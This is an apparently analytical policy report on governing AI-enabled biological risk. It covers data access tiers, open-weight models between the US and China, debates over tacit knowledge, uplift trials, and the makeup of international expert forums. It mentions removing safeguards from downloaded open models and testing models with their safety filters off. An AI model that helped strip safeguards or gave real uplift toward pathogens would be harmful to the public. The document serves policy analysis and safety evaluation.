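Bloomfield and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for restricting the data. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels develop an idea from the Asilomar entreaty on AI. Level 0, which has no restrictions, contains the vast majority of biological data. Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. Levels 2 and 3 cover data that would help a model learn what a virus does, such as which species it can infect or how easily it spreads between people. Level 4 covers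 data on variants that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics. The restrictions would apply to new data before they become generally available.

At the strictest levels, scientists would run their code inside trusted research environments, secure computer systems that release only checked results. England's OpenSAFELY already does this with health records. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledged that existing systems don't handle large AI training runs.

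A short version, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, appeared in *Science* in February 2026. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but they had in fact endorsed the more general Asilomar entreaty. Four of the *Science* authors had joined that entreaty, and two of the four sets of initials match Michael Imperiale and Russ Altman, who helped lead the summit's AI theme. Jaime Yassif, formerly of NTI, has also called for tiered access to the very large datasets that future models will need. She left open whether the limits should cover only human pathogens or a wider range of data.

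The most concrete objection came from a University of Virginia researcher who admired the proposal. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) recounts how scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus binds to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates. Data of this kind might fall under Level 3 or 4, and the World Health Organization didn't declare a pandemic until March.

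Bloomfield and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They wanted policymakers to lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, and suggested in *Science* that expert panels could provide for such exceptions. The Virginia researcher replied that a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before the panel had ever met. This is a strong objection to the panel but a weaker one to the levels, because an automatic exception, triggered when doctors reported an unknown human virus, would avoid most of the delay. However, it would also release the data when the biosecurity reasons for caution were strongest.

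Another objection concerns the supply of data. A year before the proposal in *Science*, Rosetta Commons (2025) told the US government that large, high-quality, curated datasets were the limiting factor for more powerful models, and called for more sharing. Epoch AI also thinks a lack of data limits the field more than a lack of computing power does. Bloomfield and colleagues can use the same fact to support controls, since restricting a scarce input is an effective way to control what people make from it. They also argued that common standards would improve the quality of restricted data, and that developers could release models more freely if the data needed to misuse them were harder to get. But they wanted to bar researchers from taking away the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data, so those models would not be open.

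The proposal could also fail on technical grounds. Its levels assume that models need laboratory measurements as well as sequences to learn how dangerous a virus is. Bloomfield and colleagues conceded that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this approach generalizes. Restrictions on new data would do little about sequences that are already public.

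None of these critics rejected every limit on data, and the proposal's supporters want most data to stay open. Lynda Stuart, who helped draft the protein designers' commitments, co-chaired a 2025 National Academies study that favored investing in data and monitoring for worrying abilities over broad restrictions. Political support for restrictions may be harder to find. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets, and Axios contrasted the proposal with the mission's push for speed.

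### Open weights between the United States and China

Arguments about open release also follow national lines, because many of China's leading general-purpose models have open weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models on their own servers. An agreement not to release powerful models openly would therefore restrict Chinese developers more. A Chinese expert in a forum with Anthropic and Google DeepMind could reasonably suspect that such a rule would protect American companies. An American could reply that safeguards on a closed model do little good if an attacker can download a Chinese model and remove its safeguards. The forums have not reported such an exchange, but the two sides' interests obviously conflict.

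Biological models don't divide so neatly by country. The American models Evo 2 and ESM3 both have open versions. The United States and China together produced most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, but only six of the 186 signatories of the protein designers' commitments work at Chinese institutions. None of those institutions is on the AIxBio forums' lists. The signatories promised, as individuals, to follow any commitments on responsible AI their own governments enact, so a Chinese and an American signatory could follow different rules on release.

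In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Jack Goldsmith, who works on AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argued that the two countries have a common interest in addressing these risks. He pointed out that people often develop open models under pseudonyms on international platforms, so no single government can control the work. He recommended that the United States monitor open-source sites and the dark web for dangerous projects and be willing to exchange intelligence with China. He also wanted common standards for screening laboratories that develop harmful biological agents, and thought Washington should seek China's cooperation in good faith.

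Neither recommendation would stop a Chinese company from releasing its weights, so Beijing should find them easier to accept than a limit on open models. The monitoring would probably meet more resistance. Chinese developers have little reason to welcome American intelligence agencies watching the sites where they publish, and open-source advocates in the United States may dislike it too.

Open models could also make technical cooperation easier. Members of NTI and Concordia AI's evaluation group may not share model weights with each other, but they can each download the same open model.

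## Were researchers who doubt the size of the risk included?

In 2023, before its forum existed, NTI consulted people on both sides of the debate over the size of the risk and reported that they disagreed. The best-known skeptics think AI adds less to biological risk than the forums' texts say. They are missing from the later public lists, although some of their arguments appear in those texts. Few of them think the risk is zero, and some have spent years studying how governments and terrorists tried to make biological weapons.

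### Why instructions may not be enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University in Virginia has made the fullest case for doubting the size of the risk. She studies past weapons programs, and thinks analysts have wrongly borrowed their approach from nuclear weapons, where the main difficulty is getting scarce materials. She says the main difficulty with biological weapons is getting the knowledge, according to George Mason University's (2024) summary of a podcast interview with her.

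Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by working alongside others and can't fully write it down. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that experts have predicted since the 1980s that some new technology would let untrained people make biological weapons. They said this about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR before they said it about AI. She thinks the history of real programs contradicts these predictions.

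Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff were trained and had government support, but they couldn't make the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. Even then, they spent years adapting the process to local equipment and conditions, and the weapon they finally produced differed from the original.

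She argues that AI doesn't solve this problem, because a beginner can't tell whether a chatbot's advice is right. Even correct advice takes skill to follow, and someone has to adjust it to the laboratory's own water, supplies and equipment. An expert would judge the advice better but would still need to test it.

She also rejects the idea that tacit knowledge is a set of tips that a better chatbot could spell out. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not realize they are doing anything special. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some depends on how an organization arranges its work. Secret programs usually start with little expertise, and their members can't share what they learn as freely as ordinary laboratory staff can.

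Finally, she argues that the makers of a dangerous organism would still have to produce more of it, keep it stable, test it and find a way to spread it before they had a weapon. Each stage takes different skills, and a failure at one can ruin the work done at the others. Both the American and the Soviet programs sometimes had contamination problems they couldn't overcome. AI might speed up design without bringing a program closer to success, so she wants analysts to judge a new tool by its effect on the entire process.

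Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI heard much the same from biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. In *Tacit Knowledge*, she describes a written procedure that tells a novice to move a liquid "gently". How gently depends on the molecule, the liquid and the equipment, and a novice who gets it wrong may never learn why the experiment failed. She also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about $1 billion and its own doctors and microbiologists. In 1993 its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and harmed nobody. They had started with a harmless strain and made mistakes at several later stages.

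In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, another essay in the same series, Olvera also argues that most attackers would have little reason to use a virus. They can't aim it or control when it spreads, and it may infect their own side. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack works better, and AI makes those easier too. She counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Her argument is weaker for a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, whoever they are.

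The historical cases can also be read differently. The Stepnogorsk factory was part of a military program, and a small group might be satisfied with far less than an army would need. A reader of Olvera's essay who had worked with DNA commented that she had exaggerated the difficulty, since most of the work takes ordinary coordination and first-year college chemistry. The reader thought Aum Shinrikyo had been unusually incompetent, and pointed to the Rajneeshee cult, whose members made hundreds of people in Oregon ill in 1984 by contaminating restaurant food with salmonella. But salmonella is a common cause of food poisoning, and nobody died, so the case is weak evidence about engineered pathogens. The skeptics' case may also weaken over time, since even the most skeptical of the experts Olvera interviewed expected laboratory robots eventually to take over much of the skill that people now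 learn by hand.

### RAND's reply

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND dispute the argument in a 2025 paper, which a University of Virginia researcher summarizes in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). They want analysts to stop presuming that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities and argue that an AI model could put guidance on these into words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training, who used the internet to teach himself a long series of difficult chemical steps, solved problems as they came up, and built a bomb. Brent and McKelvey consider this more complex than the laboratory manipulations that scientists use with animal viruses. They also conclude that the leading models of late 2024 could give meaningful help with a biological weapon.

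Breivik is good evidence that amateurs can master hard technical work, but biology may leave less room for error. Olvera notes that a trace of contamination rarely matters in chemistry, while a stray bacterium can take over a culture within hours. Brent and McKelvey based their conclusion about AI models on exchanges with the models, so they didn't measure what a user could then do in a laboratory.

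Part of the dispute is over the definition of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only if nobody can easily articulate it, so in their view a chatbot that explains a technique removes that part of the barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to things people can say leave out most of it. An experiment with beginners can show which view is closer to the truth, at least for the skills it covers.

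### Early tests of uplift

The first studies of uplift from AI were too weak to settle much. In December 2024 Peppin and co-authors reviewed them in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, found the research immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Some of the reviewers worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which had an interest in that conclusion, but their criticism of the methods was fair. Most of the public studies had tested planning on paper or searching for information. The few laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

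In 2024 RAND published the results of an exercise in which people played attackers and planned attacks with or without a chatbot. According to Lalitha Sundaram of the University of Cambridge, it found the chatbots' help somewhat similar to that of an ordinary internet search. She added that the chatbots still gave guidance on planning, which could matter more as laboratory work becomes automated. She thinks AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work, who is doing it and what they can already do.

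AI developers have reported larger effects. In May 2025 Anthropic published trials in which people who used its model Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon as people without it, and it put stricter safeguards on the model. In April OpenAI had warned that its models were approaching its "high" risk level. Anthropic's participants wrote plans and did not work in a laboratory, so a skeptic could accept the figure and still doubt that the plans would have worked. Both companies were also judging their own products, which gives them a reason to understate the danger, although overstating it could make them seem powerful and responsible.

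### The 2026 laboratory trial

In the largest public test so far, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day in a well-equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

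Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus not known to cause disease as a stand-in. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to work alone and choose their own materials. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, and few people in either group completed it. Four of the 77 AI users did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 people who had only the internet (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI users had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet-only group. None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants, but among the 128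 who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell growing was wider (79.7 versus 62.5 percent) and significant.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, though they put the probability that it helped at about 86 percent. AI users also got further before they stopped. When the work was divided into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

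Several findings support the skeptics. The best models outperform experts on written biology tests, yet they barely changed what novices could finish. They often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn laboratory technique by watching it. Over the eight weeks, AI users lost some confidence that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for the study predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it, overestimating both groups but the AI group by much more.

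However, more than half of the people with only the internet learned to keep human cells alive and growing. The researchers had expected this to be difficult because it relies on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Some tacit knowledge is evidently easier to pick up alone than the skeptics' examples suggest.

The trial was also too small for such low success rates, with about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. It left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the stages together, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers among the hardest parts, so a real attacker would face obstacles the participants didn't. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get help from other people. Forty percent of the AI users never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and people with more practice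 might have got more out of the models.

Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants used mid-2025 models, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The result is good evidence that the earlier models did not give beginners a virologist's skills in eight weeks, but it can't show whether today's models could.

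### Doubts about the ceiling

The trial tested only the concern about unskilled people. The other concern is that AI could help experts make something worse than any natural pathogen, and doubts about it come from an establishment source, a National Academies committee. In March 2025 the committee judged that existing biological tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, including some that might get past the screening of DNA orders. But the tools could not design a new virus, because they were poor at predicting how easily a virus would spread or how it would cause disease, according to the summary in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Sundaram reports that the committee knew of no data that could train a model to design one. The committee added that better design tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical organism.

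The committee expected this to change if automated laboratories reduced or removed the need to build and test each design. Its judgment is also a year and a half old. Since then, the researchers who fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses have reported early signs that the model can predict which variants escape immunity, a related ability.

### What NTI heard in 2023

NTI's forum grew out of a study whose researchers asked about these doubts. That study, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and an online workshop. It lists 27 participants, all apparently from American or European institutions, including laboratory scientists, DNA specialists and employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

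Nearly all the experts thought a malicious person could use a chatbot to learn how to cause harm with biology, but they disagreed about how useful the information would be. Some doubted it would add much to an ordinary search or a video of the work, which fits the trial participants' later preference for YouTube. The experts also disagreed about how much tacit knowledge a chatbot could supply and how much an attacker would need. Many of the laboratory scientists expected an attacker to need significant resources and several kinds of expertise. The experts who worked on biodesign tools warned that only a fraction of the designs succeed, and that users have to make and test many.

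Carter and colleagues reported these doubts fairly and didn't try to bring the experts to a consensus. But they gave the size of each camp only in words such as "some" and "many", so a reader can't tell whether a few or most of the experts doubted the danger. The list of participants doesn't show who took which view.

The disagreement had less effect on the recommendations, which the five authors wrote alone. They proposed an international forum, more agile national rules, tests of AI models and controls on access to them, and more research on safeguards. They also recommended better DNA screening and pandemic preparation, which would be useful whether or not the skeptics were right about AI. They left some questions open, such as whether to limit access to biodesign tools at all, but the research they asked for was mostly about which safeguards would work. They did not recommend a laboratory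 trial like the one in 2025, though such a trial could have helped resolve the experts' disagreement.

There is a reasonable defense of this. Precautions that impose little burden can be justified without a precise estimate of the risk, and waiting for better evidence could do serious harm if the risk turned out to be large. The defense is weaker for more burdensome measures, such as limiting who may use a research tool, because their value depends on how much danger they remove.

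By July 2025, the disagreement was down to half a sentence in NTI's statement. The signatories conceded that building organisms from AI designs is "not trivial", but added that the barriers continue to drop. They did not mention tacit knowledge or the argument over what chatbots add to an internet search. This is partly because a short statement meant for many signatures has less room for doubt than a long study.

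### Checking the names

Four of the 2023 study's five authors signed the statement, but only four of its 27 participants did: James Diggans, Kevin Esvelt, Becky Mackelprang and Jonas Sandbrink. Three participants are on the forum's roster: Diggans, Sella Nevo and Ryan Ritterson. NTI recorded disagreement among the participants, but 21 of the 27 have no public connection with the forum or its statement.

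The table follows six researchers who have taken a public position on the question, or have written about the evidence for it.

| Researcher | Position | NTI's 2023 participants | NTI forum's roster | Signed NTI's 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | AI doesn't remove the main barriers | No | No | No |
| Michael Montague | Very few people could misuse a viral genome | Yes | No | No |
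| Lalitha Sundaram | AI's effect depends on the stage and the user | No | No | No |
| Matt Sharkey | Thousands of people could misuse a viral genome | No | No | No |
| Greg McKelvey | Tacit knowledge is not a reliable barrier | Yes | No | No |
| Jonas Sandbrink | AI could help novices gain dangerous skills | Yes | No | Yes |

Montague took part in 2023 as a scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. He later gave Olvera a rough estimate that only 40 to 70 people in American academia have the skills, equipment and unsupervised access to misuse a viral genome. Sharkey, who works at RAND, estimated 6,000 to 10,000. They disagreed mainly about how hard one late step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. Both commented on Olvera's essays, which present the practitioners' more reassuring view, so people who share that view can still give estimates that differ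 more than a hundredfold.

McKelvey, one of the strongest critics of the tacit-knowledge argument, took part in 2023 as a White House official, so NTI heard from both McKelvey and Montague. Neither has a visible place in the forum, so the people missing from it are not all on the same side of the debate.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's absence from the named members is the most striking, because she contributed to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues), a collection NTI published on how to make biological weapons less attractive. She may have declined an invitation to the AI forum, or she may be one of its unnamed members, of whom there are at least six. The same is true of the others. Kathleen Vogel, who has also written about how analysts assess AI and biological threats, is on neither of NTI's lists.

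The other forums are harder to check because INHR names only organizations, and NTI and CACDA name only their co-chairs. INHR's endorsers include Montague's former center at Johns Hopkins, but a center's endorsement does not show what each person there thinks.

### Skeptical points in the forums' texts

The clearest sign that skeptical arguments have reached a forum is the plan for the evaluation working group that NTI and Concordia AI launched in August 2026. They wrote that higher scores on knowledge tests "may provide little evidence of increased risk" if materials, hands-on expertise or laboratory capacity are still scarce. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a very similar argument, though neither she nor any other skeptic appears in the document.

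The plan distinguishes between capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations (which test whether a model's controls stop it from giving harmful help) and uplift studies. How to interpret an uplift study depends on who took part, what they had to do and whether there were enough participants to detect a meaningful difference. NTI and Concordia AI state that none of the three directly measures biological risk.

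Before evaluators infer a change in risk from a test score, they want them to specify who the attacker is, where the attacker is working and how the harm would occur. Evaluators would then need evidence that the model removes or weakens an obstacle to that harm, or makes the harm worse. The ability to answer an exam question about viruses would not be enough by itself, but the ability to work out why an experiment failed might be, if it let someone complete a step they otherwise couldn't.

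An evaluator with only the models' test scores would have expected a large effect on novices, but the Massachusetts trial found a small and uncertain one. The trial's low statistical power is a reason not to treat that result as reassurance, and NTI and Concordia AI make the same point about capability tests. A low score helps to rule out an ability only if the test could have detected it and the evaluators drew out the model's best performance.

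These cautions don't commit the group to the skeptics' conclusion. The sentence about knowledge tests is conditional, and the group's members may believe the obstacles it mentions are disappearing. But a member who thought the risk was exaggerated could cite that sentence against a company or government that announced a new danger based on a test score. NTI does not name who wrote the plan, so the wording may have come from skeptics in the group or from evaluators who had learned the limits of their own tests.

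A fainter trace of the skeptics' argument appears in INHR's recommendation that governments share methods for testing AI models together with robots and other tools, instead of one model at a time. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to judging a single tool in isolation, but she considers the whole process of making a weapon, including the people and how they organize their work. INHR's recommendations still focus on technology and do not mention tacit knowledge.

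### Do advocacy groups favor the worst case?

Olvera says skeptics seem rare because the people who understand the work best are in laboratories, government agencies and the national security world, and they seldom write for the public. In Olvera's account, advocacy and policy organizations do so instead, and their incentives push them to emphasize worst cases.

The explanation fits some of the evidence. More than a third of the signatories of NTI's statement work at advocacy groups, think tanks and other nonprofits. NTI also changed its emphasis when publicizing its *AIxBio Horizon Scan: Spring 2026*. In its summary of the paper, NTI described "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools over the previous few months, but in the headline of its blog post about it, NTI wrote that "accelerating capabilities require urgent oversight". NTI explained that small advances add up to a significant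 trend, which is a defensible view, but someone who read only the headline would be more alarmed than someone who read the summary.

But Olvera based her claim about incentives on what practitioners told her, and she works for a policy institute herself. Practitioners have incentives too. Laboratory scientists may play down a danger that could lead to new restrictions on their research, and a company that sells AI models may prefer to hear that the danger is small.

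Research funded by biosecurity donors hasn't always produced alarming results, either. Sentinel Bio, whose representative sits in NTI's forum, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, helped pay for the trial by Hong and colleagues. Each had a seat on the trial's advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. The researchers published a less alarming main result than their experts had predicted.

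A better defense of the forums is that a meeting on how to reduce a risk will attract people who take the risk seriously. They have to agree on safeguards, and someone who argued at every session that none were needed would slow the work down. This justifies leaving out a person who thinks there is nothing to do, but not Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has spent her career on biological weapons and proposes measures of her own. She wants stronger export controls, which force a secret program to make do with materials and equipment that may not fit together. She also wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, because even the threat of a visit has led past programs to stop work or move their equipment. She would disagree with the forums about where to direct the effort.

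She also thinks regulation shouldn't be the first response to a new technology, and that any rules should be based on long observation of scientists who use AI in their experiments. Such observations could help the evaluation group, which plans to study how test scores relate to what people can actually do. But she is unlikely to be in the group to suggest this, because its members must come from organizations that develop or conduct biological evaluations of AI. The team that ran the Massachusetts trial would be more likely to qualify.

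## Did the composition change what was recommended?

The composition of the forums probably changed some of the wording. The clearest case is the joint text by American and Chinese experts, which mentions only private groups and individuals as likely attackers. Other differences between the forums' texts have more ordinary explanations, such as who drafted them and how many people had to agree.

Four texts from groups of different make-up appeared between July 2025 and February 2026. The 43 signatories of NTI's statement work in many countries. INHR's twenty recommendations came out of a dialogue among American, Chinese and other members. Only Americans and Chinese took part in the talks that led to NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which has seven points. The Federation of American Scientists'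 *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable that the Federation, a policy organization in Washington, held there on 12 June 2025 with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

More than 50 experts came to the roundtable. The Federation didn't publish their names or nationalities, but the only officials it mentioned were American. They came from the offices of two members of Congress and from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The Federation also wrote almost all of its policy options for the US government. Most participants were therefore probably American, although some from universities and companies may not have been.

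| | NTI signatories, July 2025 | INHR recommendations, December 2025 | NTI and CACDA, February 2026 | Federation of American Scientists, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who stands behind it** | 43 individuals | 15 organizations | Two co-chairs | Staff only |
| **The risk** | AI lowers barriers, raises the ceiling and weakens defenses | Misuse or accidents with global consequences | Misuse of bioscience, with AI as one cause | AI spreads skills and strengthens experts, but many dangers are still speculative |
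| **Possible attackers** | "Malicious actors", undefined | Malicious actors, including terrorists | Non-state actors | Malicious actors of varying skill; states in a background paper |
| **Open release** | Nothing | Governments should consider when limits might be appropriate | Nothing | Nothing specific, but developers could restrict access by risk |
| **Synthesis screening** | Only as a defense that AI could defeat | Governments should establish screening policies | Should be mandatory | The US government could strengthen it |
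| **Economic development** | A benefit of AI | Economic well-being as a benefit of AI | A benefit that guardrails should protect | Only in a background paper |
| **Domestic law** | Nothing | Each government designs its own policies | Screening should fit each country's laws | US policy only |
| **Help for poorer countries** | None | None | None | None |

### A description of the risk and a general call

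The signatories of NTI's nine-paragraph statement ask for specific kinds of work only in the last sentence. They want governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance mechanisms, technical guardrails and other approaches. People who favor licensing AI models and people who want only voluntary measures could both sign that.

The signatories described the risk more specifically. Besides the lower barriers and the higher ceiling, they warned that AI could help attackers evade disease surveillance, make treatments fail and get past synthesis screening. They also said weaker defenses could make biological weapons seem more useful and so encourage destabilizing attacks. This argument applies to armies at least as well as to terrorists, but the signatories didn't say which they had in mind.

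In its news release, NTI went further and recommended three actions. It said governments and private funders should pay for guardrails, following a comprehensive research agenda. It also said funders should reward responsible development and work with the Bio Funders Compact, an agreement to consider biosecurity when making grants. Finally, it said governments should promote good practices through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. NTI clearly presented these as its own recommendations, but it also said the statement highlights the need for "a comprehensive set of national and international governance measures", which is stronger than anything the signatories wrote.

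The actions follow from work NTI had already started. At its June 2024 meeting in Cambridge, NTI asked experts to develop a comprehensive research agenda based on its 2023 study.

NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) announced a Geneva event where Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Lagos-based consortium, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and former NTI consultant Nikki Teran would discuss the statement with people working on the Biological Weapons Convention. So participants from Nigeria and China had a public role in promoting the text. NTI hasn't described what role, if any, they had in writing it.

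### When to regulate open models

INHR's tenth recommendation, on open models, commits governments to very little. INHR recommends that they analyze the benefits and risks of different ways to release models with dangerous abilities, then consider when regulation "might be appropriate", including limits on access to a model's code, training data, weights and documentation. For example, INHR says governments should consider whether and how to limit open access to the weights of a model trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

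The cautious wording on open models looks deliberate, because the wording varies from point to point. The introduction asks governments only to consider any of the twenty measures, but INHR goes on to recommend that they require regular safety evaluations, establish synthesis screening policies and designate an official contact for AIxBio. It is almost as cautious about legal mandates as about open models, suggesting that governments consider mandates where competition stops companies from adopting good practices voluntarily.

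Chinese influence is a plausible reason, since many of China's leading general-purpose models have open weights and four of the endorsers are Chinese. But the mostly American roundtable didn't lead to a firm limit either. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that developers could give users different levels of access according to risk, and left open what to do about models that anyone can download.

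NTI took a much firmer position a month after INHR published its recommendations. In NTI's framework for managed access, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello sorted biological tools into risk levels and recommended full open release only for the lowest. At higher levels, users would have to show a legitimate purpose. Developers could ease these checks by running the model on their own servers.

Carter and Butchello interviewed developers, funders and other experts and held an online workshop in September 2025, but they stressed that they alone wrote the framework. They could therefore take a position that some of the people they consulted might have rejected. Their subject was also narrower than INHR's. A rule for specialized biological tools would affect relatively few people, while limits on general-purpose models could affect millions who have no interest in biology. This gave INHR's members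 good reason to be more careful, whatever their nationality.

### Non-state actors and mandatory screening

NTI and CACDA made cooperation against misuse by non-state actors (people and groups outside government) the first of their seven priorities, and they didn't mention government weapons programs. NTI's signatories had referred only to malicious actors in the July 2025 statement, and Yassif referred to terrorist groups and other malicious actors when she wrote for NTI in February 2026. The narrower term, non-state actors, appears in the text that a Chinese organization had to agree to.

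A statement about government programs would have been difficult for both sides. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that China has always carried out its obligations under the Biological Weapons Convention, so CACDA could hardly sign a text that implied otherwise. American experts might have had to accept a similar implication about their own government. Goldsmith said that biological weapons threats have historically come mainly from states, but thought that the two countries could more easily cooperate on dangers that come from neither of them.

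Another group of Chinese and Western scientists also singled out non-state actors. At the fifth International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in London in April 2026, they drafted and signed a joint statement on cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that non-state groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, two of the scientists who founded the series, had also signed NTI's statement, which left "malicious actors" undefined. The difference suggests that a statement's wording depends partly on what the group can agree on, although the London warning was about cyberattacks.

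Although NTI and CACDA focused on private attackers, they recommended mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders and of the customers who place them, a firmer request for regulation than any in the other three texts. INHR asked for screening policies that could include rules on checking customers. Its request was broader, however, because the policies would also apply to buyers of synthetic DNA and to makers of machines that let a laboratory produce its own.

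Screening fits the concern with private attackers because it mainly affects people who have to order DNA from a company. A government with a secret weapons program could make its own DNA or instruct a domestic supplier to fill the order, so a screening requirement would hinder either government little even if it had such a program. Each would also benefit if customers refused by its own suppliers couldn't buy from suppliers in the other country.

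The qualification is that screening should be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". A government could use this wording to excuse weak rules, because NTI and CACDA set no minimum standard and proposed no way to check compliance. But both organizations are nongovernmental, so any mandatory rule would have to go through national legislation or regulation anyway. The phrase probably made the request easier to sign without changing much about how it would work.

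They were firmest on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known living things. They reaffirmed that nobody, whether a government or a terrorist, should ever create such organisms. The two sides may have agreed on this easily because neither country would have to give up an existing organism.

Chinese organizations will also endorse texts about states if these refer to the Biological Weapons Convention and not to anyone's conduct. Four Chinese institutions endorsed INHR's recommendation that governments reaffirm the international norm against biological weapons and consider a process for giving the convention's members scientific support. A text that accused a particular government would presumably have lost some of its endorsers.

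### Requests from poorer countries

None of the four texts contains a request for help for poorer countries, although people from those countries took part in at least two of the processes. Seven of NTI's signatories work in lower-income countries. An Indian speaker, Ravi Panwar, spoke at INHR's launch event in December 2025, and the Guinean and Indian endorsers were among the event's co-sponsors.

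The subject had come up at the first meeting of NTI's forum. The July 2025 signatories wrote that AI could reduce disease and drive economic development around the world, but didn't discuss who would pay for this or how unevenly the benefits might spread.

People have made specific requests in other settings. In *Panellists Recommendations* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Julius Cesar Trajano recommended that biological security centers offer practitioners in the Global South more training in cyberbiosecurity. This means protecting biological data and equipment from computer attacks. Trajano works in Singapore, a high-income country, so where people work is an imperfect guide to whose needs they will raise. UNIDIR published the recommendation under his name, and he didn't need other panelists to agree.

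CEPI has had to deal with the question in practice because it is building an AI system to speed up pandemic response. It considers giving responsible users "in any part of the world" the data and tools they need a key challenge. Experts discussed this at a technical meeting in November 2025 and again at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi, which CEPI held with the World Health Organization's Africa office. African participants may have made the subject more prominent in Nairobi, but CEPI would have had to address it anyway, since its system would be of little use if people in the countries with outbreaks couldn't use it.

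Carter and Butchello also made equitable access one of the two central principles of NTI's framework. They wanted the criteria for using a tool to accommodate legitimate researchers in different circumstances, and recommended that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. These measures could help scientists in poorer countries more than anything in the international statement would, although Carter and Butchello didn't propose them as aid for those countries. A paper's subject can evidently matter more to its recommendations than its authors' nationalities.

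The NTI–CACDA statement also lacks some themes that Chinese officials regularly raise. In November 2025, the month of the Beijing dialogue, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a text on biosecurity that called for taking better account of developing countries' views and protecting the right to peaceful uses of biotechnology. NTI and CACDA mentioned neither. They did say that AIxBio should support economic development, but this is poor evidence of Chinese influence because NTI's signatories had said the same seven months earlier, without CACDA's involvement.

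### Staff, funders, consensus and timing

Much of the texts' content comes from the staff who drafted them. Experts from INHR and CNAS drafted the twenty recommendations, and the Federation's staff wrote its list of policy options after the roundtable. NTI hasn't said who wrote its statement, but the description of the risk resembles NTI's earlier work.

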